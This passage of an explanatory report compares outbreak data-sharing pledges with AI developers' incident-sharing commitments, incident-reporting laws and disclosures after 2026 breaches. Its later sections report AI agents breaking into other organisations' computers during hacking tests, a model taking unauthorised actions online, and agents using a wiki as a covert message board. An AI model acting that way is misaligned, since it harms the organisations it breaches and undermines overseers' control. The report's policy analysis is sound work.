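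Yet in the registry data, plans to share were more common among studies in poorer countries. Merson and colleagues found plans to share patient records in 16.2% of the studies that recruited only in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 9.2% of those that recruited only in high-income ones. The figure was 50.3% for studies in sub-Saharan Africa. Much of this may be due to differences in how registries collect this information. On the Pan African Clinical Trial Registry, 94.6% of studies said they would share, while some other registries recorded hardly any answers. Stating a plan also takes little effort. Still, the figures make it hard to blame low levels of sharing on reluctance in poorer countries, since most studies in rich ones had no plan to share either.

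### The Rapid Review publishers' deposit rule

eLife announced that, from 20 January 2021, the original members of the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative would require authors to put the data behind a COVID-19 paper in a public repository and name the repository in the data availability statement. The journals would no longer accept an offer to share data on request unless there was a legal or ethical reason, and authors would have to declare any exception at submission. The group also strongly encouraged authors to cite data and software formally.

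Sarah Greaves, who coordinated the initiative, explained the rule by saying that data "available on request is often not truly available". The rule therefore addressed the weakness that Larrègue and colleagues had found in preprints two months earlier. But it came almost a year after the Wellcome statement, when journals had already published much of the early research on the disease.

It also covered only some of the signatories. The original group included PLOS, Hindawi, the Royal Society, Cambridge University Press and BMC (part of Springer Nature). New members such as Oxford University Press were to adopt the rule later. Elsevier, Wiley, Sage, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were not original members.

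The members registered their policies with FAIRsharing, an online directory of data standards and repositories based at Oxford. According to the Oxford e-Research Centre's *COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative report shows COVID research is freely accessible* (2021), the 14 policies on record recommended 137 repositories. This range helps authors find a suitable archive but makes it harder for others to find all the data on one subject. Waltman and colleagues suggest that publishers, funders and institutions agree on common templates for their data policies.

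There seems to be no published count of how many authors complied with the deposit rule. In McGuinness and Sheppard's sample, 22 of the 57 papers subject to similar requirements did not have open data. Most of those 22 papers' authors had put the data in a controlled archive or cited legal restrictions. A few offered the data only on request or described it too vaguely for anyone to find, and the journals still published their papers.

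## Whether the promises carried over to later outbreaks

Wellcome presented the 2016 statement as a commitment for Zika and future emergencies, and the 2020 signatories wrote that they intended to apply the same principles to similar outbreaks. These commitments should have made further appeals unnecessary, but Wellcome organised new statements for Ebola in 2018 and the coronavirus in 2020, and governments appealed again over mpox in 2022.

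The renewals did not always keep the full scope of the promise. In 2016 the funders said they would require sharing from researchers whose work was relevant to public health emergencies in general. The 2018 version, Wellcome's *Sharing research findings and data relevant to the Ebola outbreak*, limited this promise to work relevant to that outbreak.

### How long the 2016 statement had an effect

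Chiarelli and colleagues used Zika research to test whether such a statement has lasting effects. From 2016 to 2020, 7% of signatories' Zika papers had preprints and 7% had data deposits, compared with 2% and 3% of other Zika papers. Both shares were also higher at first for signatories' Zika papers than for their papers on other viral diseases spread by insects and similar carriers, but the other papers had caught up by 2020. Chiarelli and colleagues concluded that the statement had probably contributed to preprints and data deposits in 2016 and 2017, and that any effect was unlikely to have lasted beyond 2018. They found no clear effect on free access or on the number of data availability statements.

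The catching up could also have been a sign of success. If a funder had responded to the 2016 statement with a rule for all infectious diseases, its dengue papers would have caught up with its Zika papers, and the comparison would have shown the effect disappearing because it had spread. But Norton's survey in late 2018 found that few funders had adopted even a rule for emergencies. Preprints were also becoming more common everywhere, rising from less than 1% of life science papers in 2016 to 10.7% in 2023, according to Levchenko and colleagues. So it is more likely that everyone else caught up for reasons unrelated to the statement.

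The end date is approximate. The share of signatories' Zika papers that mentioned a data deposit peaked at 10% in 2019, when the figure for other Zika papers was 5%. With percentages this small, a few papers can move the peak by a year.

Preprints were rare in both the Zika and the Ebola epidemics, even though Wellcome, the Gates Foundation, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Médecins Sans Frontières encouraged them. *Preprints*, a study of both epidemics, matched preprints to their journal versions and found that the preprints appeared a median of about 150 days earlier. Only 7% of the matched Ebola preprints contained original data, compared with 46% of the Zika ones. The increase fits the timing of the 2016 statement, but biologists were also starting to use new preprint servers in those years.

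Chiarelli and colleagues warned against assuming that the 2020 statement would fade in the same way, because its signatories accounted for a much larger share of the research and its measured effects were bigger. They also thought publishers might reuse their COVID-19 procedures, and publishers had a chance to do so within months, when mpox broke out.

### Mpox in 2022

In July 2022 WHO declared an international emergency over mpox, a relative of smallpox then called monkeypox. On 4 August science advisers from 21 countries and the European Commission wrote to publishers. *A call for public access to monkeypox related research and data* (Nelson, Wolinetz and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the letter. The advisers asked publishers to put their papers on mpox and related viruses in public repositories, in a form that software could read and with broad rights of reuse, and to keep them open for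 at least the duration of the crisis. They also asked publishers to encourage authors to deposit their data.

The advisers recalled how scientists had shared results on COVID-19, Ebola and Zika, but they did not mention Wellcome's 2020 statement. They asked publishers to "voluntarily agree", although the largest publishers had already written that they intended to do what the advisers were asking. The advisers may have left the statement out because their governments had not organised it, and its lack of a definite trigger probably contributed.

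Publishers responded quickly to mpox. By 15 August, Springer Nature and Elsevier were making their mpox papers free to read, and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, *Science* and others had promised to do the same, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *The scholarly publishing community and research organizations respond* (2022). Taylor & Francis followed, according to Research Professional News' *Taylor and Francis joins other major publishers*. The White House list did not include Wiley or Sage, the other two of the five largest publishers, but the list was early, so their absence does not show that either refused.

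According to Polish News' *As U.S. declares public health emergency, science leaders ask publishers for access*, recent mpox papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* were already open before the letter, and many journals routinely gave free access to work on emerging diseases. Part of the promise had probably become a habit at the leading medical journals. The letter mattered more for specialist journals and for back issues, which were especially valuable for mpox because scientists had studied the virus for decades.

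The big publishers opened their collections about three months after the outbreak began in May, but less than two weeks after the letter. Since they could act that fast, most of the delay probably came from waiting for a request. A trigger agreed in 2020, such as the first WHO report of an outbreak in several countries, could have prevented much of the delay.

Elsevier responded to mpox much as it had to COVID-19. According to Library Learning Space, it set up an information centre with a collection for text mining, shared the material with WHO and sent articles to PubMed Central "for as long as the Monkeypox public health emergency is ongoing". WHO ended that emergency in May 2023 and declared another over mpox in August 2024. If Elsevier meant WHO's emergency, its terms allowed it to withdraw access to the papers for the fifteen months in between, and to wait for a new request before restoring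 it.

The National Library of Medicine had meanwhile tightened the conditions for its archive, PMC. Most of the archive's COVID-19 papers had come on temporary terms, but the *PMC Mpox Collection* required each article to carry a machine-readable licence stating the terms of reuse, preferably a Creative Commons one.

Researchers also began posting preprints before the letter. Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the preprints*, identified 76 mpox preprints posted between May and August 2022. *Methods for conducting a living evidence profile on mpox* describes a database that held 496 studies six months into the outbreak, of which 119 were preprints not yet published in a journal. Of the 377 published studies, 73 (19%) had first appeared as preprints, compared with the 5% that Waltman and colleagues found for COVID-19.

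The comparison somewhat overstates how common preprints were for mpox relative to COVID-19, because the mpox database contained primary research, whereas the COVID-19 count covered every field and kind of paper, including some that rarely have preprints. A different comparison avoids part of this problem by counting preprints and journal papers separately, so that a study published in both forms counts twice. By this count, preprints made up 34% of the mpox literature (192 of 569 items). For COVID-19, *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* gives about 35% at the end of April 2020 and 25% at the end of October. So preprints were at least not much rarer for mpox, although the outbreak was far smaller. These counts are good evidence that many researchers kept posting preprints, but they don't separate signatories from others, so they are not good evidence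 that the 2020 statement was the reason.

### Ebola in 2026

Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, reported an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo on 15 May 2026. According to ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026), WHO declared an international emergency two days later. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic. No vaccine or treatment for it had been approved, so early results from laboratories and trials were especially valuable.

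Wellcome responded to the declaration by calling for global collaboration on surveillance, contact tracing and safe burials, but did not mention data sharing or the 2020 statement. The research funders' network met on 21 May, and the needs its members discussed included better information-sharing (GloPID-R, 2026). The network also publicised a web page that tracks research grants for the outbreak, but did not refer to the 2020 statement either. There seems to have been no new joint call to publishers.

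The silence may mean that funders and journals considered early sharing so normal that it needed no reminder, or that they forgot the promise. GloPID-R's wish for better information-sharing doesn't show which is true, because it came up alongside coordinating investments and avoiding duplicate work, and may have had little to do with research data.

At least one team published quickly. *The Lancet* had published a paper identifying a previously unreported variant of the virus by 21 July (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026), about two months after the declaration. But the signatories had promised to release data before publication, so the date the team first made its sequences public would be a better test than the date of the paper.

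Some decisions about data were also outside the control of journals and funders. The United States has agreements with Congo and Uganda that include unpublished terms on sharing pathogens and data. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response to COVID-19, points out in *Guarantee Equitable Access to Bundibugyo Ebola Countermeasures and Publish a Transparent Roadmap* that it is therefore unclear how the agreements will affect access to any products made with the shared samples and data.

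### Rules that apply without an emergency

The letter on mpox irritated some supporters of open access. *Monkeypox and open access* (2022), from cOAlition S, a group of research funders that require open access, counts it as the fourth such appeal in less than seven years. Johan Rooryck, the group's director at the time, argued that funders should stop asking publishers for favours and instead make it a condition of every grant that papers come out with an open licence on the day of publication, whatever the disease. Under such a rule, nobody has to decide whether an outbreak is serious enough, and publishers have no paywall to restore afterwards, as some did with COVID-19 papers.

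Several large funders now have rules of this kind. Since July 2025 the NIH has required researchers to make their accepted manuscripts free in PubMed Central as soon as the journal publishes them. Since January 2025 the Gates Foundation has gone further, requiring grantees to post a preprint and to open the underlying data as far as law and ethics allow. Both organisations signed the 2016 statement. Levchenko and colleagues add that since 2016 several funders have considered preprints when deciding on grants, which gives researchers another reason to post them.

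In an outbreak, a rule that requires access on publication doesn't help during the months before a paper comes out. Requiring preprints can make findings available sooner, since preprints in the Zika and Ebola epidemics typically appeared about 150 days before the journal version. Neither rule covers the interim data that researchers collect before writing a paper. The European Commission's one-month grant condition does, but it applies only once triggered. A funder could require preprints and open data at all times, and add a deadline for sharing interim data that takes effect when an outbreak starts.

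Rooryck concedes that a funder's rule will not make past papers open. Such a rule also does not cover research that nobody specifically funded. The evaluators of the 2020 statement hand-checked papers without funding information, and the results suggest that between 22% and 46% of all the COVID-19 papers they collected had no funder. Journals could cover these papers with standing rules. eLife already reviews only papers that have a preprint, and the earlier comparison of preprints with published papers suggests that journals get much more open data when they require it.

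Chiarelli and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature that preprints and data sharing are likely to become widespread only if funders and institutions reward or require them. The evidence is not conclusive, because no outbreak has yet allowed a comparison of funders with and without the newer rules. Still, a grant condition is easier to enforce than a joint statement, because the funder can withhold money from a researcher who ignores it.

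### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments have tried to use a treaty to make sharing last. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. An annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing will set out the rules on sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of what they produce during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

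The benefits would be a real addition to what funders and journals have offered. The Wellcome statements asked people to share but gave them nothing in return, although scientists in poorer countries had reason to fear that richer countries would profit first. The three approaches differ in other ways too:

| | Joint statement | Standing rule of a funder | Treaty annex, if countries adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
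| Whom it binds | Nobody legally; signatories promise | Researchers with a grant | Countries that ratify the Agreement |
| What brings it into force | A new outbreak, in practice a new call | The grant itself | Detection of a pathogen with pandemic potential |
| What people must share | Papers, preprints and data | Papers, sometimes preprints and data | Samples and genetic sequences |

The treaty duty would begin when a country detects a pathogen, without waiting for WHO to declare an emergency. One funder gave the lack of a declaration as its reason for not signing the Ebola statement in 2018. But the treaty's definition of a pathogen is unsettled. Under the draft being discussed in September 2026, which Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes in *WHO*, a pathogen counts if it could spread persistently among people and cause a pandemic emergency. A government could argue that Ebola does not count because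 it has never come close to causing a pandemic. Negotiators were still discussing a list of examples, which would help, and a possible exclusion of influenza viruses. If they exclude influenza entirely, the annex will not cover H5N1 bird flu, although an older WHO framework on pandemic influenza does provide for countries to share such viruses.

The main dispute is over what to require of people who use the sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want anyone to be able to download sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that WHO could not then tell which companies had used their data, and would have no contract entitling it to a share of the vaccines. Anonymous access is the simplest way to spread a sequence, and it worked for the first coronavirus genome in January 2020. But GISAID became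 popular even though its users had to identify themselves, so registration alone need not slow research much. A contract that obliges companies to hand over part of their production demands more, and might lead some to avoid the system.

Member states missed their first deadline for the annex, the Assembly of May 2026. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until the annex is finished, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, a WHO release carried in Africa Global Village. The Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Meetings in July and September 2026 ended without consensus. In November the member states said they still meant to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). As of December 2026, six years after COVID-19 vaccines came into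 use, the Agreement binds no country. The United States has left both the negotiations and WHO, and a finished annex would not bind it unless it joined the Agreement.

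## What AI developers have promised to share

When an AI system does serious harm, other developers may be running systems with the same flaw and could immediately use the logs and test results from that system's developer. An incident report is a developer's account of such an event, whether it goes to a victim, a regulator, other developers or the public. Between July 2023 and September 2026, the large developers made five sets of promises about safety. As far as the published texts show, none of them requires a developer to send an incident report to other developers.

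### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

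"Work toward" is about as weak as "work together to help ensure" in Wellcome's 2020 statement, and the details do not make it much stronger. According to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, each company would set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information about new capabilities and threats. A company could therefore keep the promise by joining a forum, even if no member shared any information.

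The commitment has no deadline and no defined event that would trigger sharing. PBS reported at the time that the companies had not settled who would audit their systems or hold them accountable. The scope was also odd because, read literally, neither version covered a failure in a model already on sale. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any that companies had already released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

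### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator required.

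The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after most of the others.

Information sharing accounted for four of the indicators:

| Indicator | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Has joined a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
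| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with a government | 2 |

That makes 34 points out of a possible 64, or 53%, the same as the average for all eight commitments. But every company got the first point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Without that first point, the score for information sharing falls to 18 out of 48, or 38%.

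Even 38% may be too high, because OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with a government by signing memoranda that let the institute test their models. The memoranda are evidence that the institute could get access, but not that either company ever told it about a problem. The score could also be too low, because companies may share information confidentially and have good reasons not to say so publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of sharing.

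The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. They would have agreed on about half if both had awarded points at random at the average rate. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and resolved their differences by discussion.

*MIT Technology Review* reached a similar conclusion after asking the companies directly. On the first anniversary of the commitments, it wrote to the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, the companies had made progress on testing their models and on watermarking, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information.

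The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the companies founded in July 2023. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies that signed first scored well because the commitments already suited the way they worked. The same may be true of the Forum's members, so the gap doesn't show that membership made them more open. Wellcome's signatories, too, may have signed a pledge that already suited the way they worked.

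Nobody seems to have scored the same commitments since, but at least one figure would probably be higher now. The newsletter Superintelligence reported in 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Google and Microsoft were among the 16 companies in the study, so the number that get the point for sharing with a government might rise to four, still only a quarter of the total.

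### Seoul, May 2024

AI companies made the next set of promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported 16 signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The original group was considerably more international than the White House list, with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

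The Seoul commitments mainly concern what a company does about its own models. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a framework describing both. It also promised to tell the public how it carried out these commitments, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. In that case, it would give the details to trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate".

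The Seoul commitments include information sharing only in a list of good practices that the companies said they would follow, again worded as "work toward". They don't require a company to report an incident to anyone. If a company discovered that its model had broken into a hospital's computers, it could keep the commitments by handling the problem according to its framework, without telling anyone outside the company.

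An earlier promise to the British government shows that such arrangements can start slowly. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. Five months is a short time to arrange secure access to a valuable model, and some agreements did follow. *Superintelligence* reported that Microsoft signed one with the British institute in 2026.

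### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement that comes closer than any of the other texts to a system for sharing information between developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

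- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model that compromise its safety or security, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

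Only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine safety or security purposes for which they may use it, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member could not, for example, use a rival's warning about a new capability to build a better product. The Forum also had to ensure that the exchange protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another.

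These protections address the fear of helping a rival, which the Wellcome statements mostly did not. The Forum's members agreed on limits to what a recipient could do with the information before anyone had to share it. They could do this because there were only six of them, all with lawyers and a continuing relationship. The genome laboratories that agreed on early data release in Bermuda were in a somewhat similar position.

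But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as a way to "facilitate" or "enable" sharing. The Forum has not published the full text. A comment in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot know whether or how the members would enforce it. They also cannot know whether a member that discovers a dangerous flaw must tell the others, or how soon.

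The three categories do not fit every incident well either. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into another company's servers during a test. The threat category covers attacks on models, but here the model is the attacker. The developer could share what the break-in revealed about the model's hacking ability as a capability of concern, or the weakness in its safeguards as a vulnerability. But no category covers the event itself, including its timeline, its victims and the mistakes by the developer's staff. Other developers would need much of that information to check whether the same thing could happen to them.

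The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have used the system to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling dangerous questions about biology and cybersecurity. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the sharing mechanism was in place. Neither account gives the number of reports, the companies that sent them or the time they took, so there is no way to tell whether members share most of what they find or only what they lose little by sharing.

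One reported use of the Forum suggests that developers share readily when they face a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to exchange ways of detecting Chinese companies that were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to the blog post *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Each company loses money if the copying continues, and none is embarrassed to admit that someone has copied its model. A developer whose own system has caused harm has a reason not to share, since a report could damage its reputation and help its rivals.

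The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership, but in May it still described the exchange as a pilot among the six. xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not members, so a warning sent through the Forum would not reach several companies that might need it.

### Evaluators and auditors, September 2026

By September 2026 several companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and developers were under pressure to let outsiders check their work. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses both pledges. Within days OpenAI also said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to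 Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could learn of an incident much earlier than the public and notice if a company's account left something out. But both pledges cover access for evaluators, not sharing information with other developers. The terms under which the evaluators work determine whether anyone else learns what they have found.

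The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The two-page text, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, describes four layers of control:

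- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team verifies that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

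Reporting under the accord therefore goes no further than the company's own board. The signatories have no duty to tell the government, the victims or other developers about an incident. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and could discuss incidents there, but the accord does not require it. The accord is also voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could pass their audits without meeting the same standard.

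Unlike the Wellcome statement, the accord soon had deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They would set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but none of the announced milestones concerns sharing the auditor's findings.

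The federal government has another arrangement for reviewing new models, but its terms were either still secret when the companies signed the accord or had only recently become public. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June, and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. It may be sensible to keep the details of a dangerous capability confidential, but it is harder to justify keeping the rules secret, because outsiders then can't tell what the companies have agreed to disclose.

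### The Paris call of November 2026

The Paris call for AI safety and security, a French initiative published on 9 November 2026, was the first text to mention early warnings of incidents. Its signatories included France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten signatory companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the call remained open to them.

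Signatories agreed to more information sharing and to "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* They would also build a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, without sensitive information. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that they want to classify incidents the same way and speed up information exchange between developers and governments.

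Common classifications would be useful, because a warning system needs some agreement on what counts as serious. But the call has no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but it would not work without regulators to follow it up. He said the industry's voluntary promises had already failed. Compliance with the 2023 commitments was patchy rather than absent, so "failed" is too strong as a general verdict, but his point about follow-up fits what happened to Wellcome's statement.

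| Commitment | Who signed | Information covered | Who receives it | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | Companies and governments, through a forum | None | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | How a company manages severe risks | The public; trusted parties for sensitive details | None for sharing | Nobody named |
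| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | 6 members | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Members only | None published | Not public |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | What evaluators see inside the company | The evaluators | None | The evaluators |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Results of controls and audits | The company's board committee | None | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
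| Paris call, November 2026 | A few governments and 7 to 10 companies | Early warnings of serious incidents; non-sensitive risk assessments | Governments and developers; the public for the assessments | A serious incident, still to be defined | Nobody named |

### Laws that require incident reports

The European Union, California and New York have gone further than any of these promises by making some incident reports compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2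 August 2026.

A code of practice sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Commission published it in July 2025, but the Act's requirement applies to every developer of such a model. Under the code, a company must send a first report within 2 days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Updates and a final report follow.

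California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

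| Law | First report due | Recipient | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority in the urgent case | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

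What a developer must report also depends on how each set of rules defines an incident. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. So if an agent broke into a company's servers and copied its files without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it in California. The EU's code is more likely to cover this, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

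All these reports go to authorities, and none of the three laws gives other developers a right to see them. The European authorities must protect the trade secrets they receive. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. A competitor could therefore wait about a year to learn that something had gone wrong, and the summary might not be detailed enough to help it find the same flaw in its own model. An authority could warn developers sooner, but it would need staff who can recognise which reports matter to other developers.

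The Frontier Model Forum considers this one-way flow normal. Its May 2026 brief distinguishes incident reporting, which gives authorities oversight after a defined event, from information sharing, in which companies exchange what they know before anything serious happens. The Forum wants near misses to be handled through voluntary information sharing, and warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. It also argues for narrow definitions, since too many reports would make the serious ones harder to notice.

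Its members are among the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow definitions. Their argument about volume is still a good one, because publishers sent WHO more manuscripts than it could use. But the division between the two systems leaves a gap. The law requires developers to report a serious incident to an authority that may not be able to repair other companies' models, while under the voluntary channel the developer decides whether to tell the companies that can.

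### Incident reports between governments

In the autumn of 2026 governments also began to discuss telling one another about incidents. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland organised a statement that called for, among other things, shared reporting of serious safety incidents. Representatives of 21 countries signed it at first and nine more countries followed, but the United States and China did not sign. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would test secure ways of exchanging reports, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. He wanted the pilot to include near misses, as in aviation, and lessons from businesses that use the models as well as from governments. Those businesses might notice a fault before the developer does,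 and they have less reason to hide it.

Separately, the White House announced a US-China channel for AI incidents on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. It was still being built on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

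The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for instance, an American company's agent attacked a Chinese network by accident. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and the White House accord does not require its signatories to tell the administration about incidents. Under SB 53, a developer's first report may reach a state office in California 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. By then the Chinese government might already have drawn conclusions about who ordered the attack.

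## What AI developers disclosed after the breaches of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had to decide what to disclose about AI agents that had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The best-documented breaches, at OpenAI and Anthropic, happened during tests of how well the models could hack, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The main disclosures were as follows:

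| Date | Who told whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | An AI agent system of unknown origin had broken into its servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Its first account of the attack |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified three organisations, but could reach only two at first | Its Claude models had broken into their systems |
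| 30 July | Anthropic told the public | The same three breaches, the earliest from April |
| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests |
| 5 August | Meta told the public | One breach |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports | A detailed account of the Hugging Face attack and the warning signs before it |
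| 5 September | OpenAI confirmed a Reuters story | Its agents had used a German wiki as a message board |
| 9 September | Anthropic told the public | A fourth breach, from January |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government | An agent had reached a Medicare portal on 18 June |
| September | Google confirmed a press report | Breaches dating from May |

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

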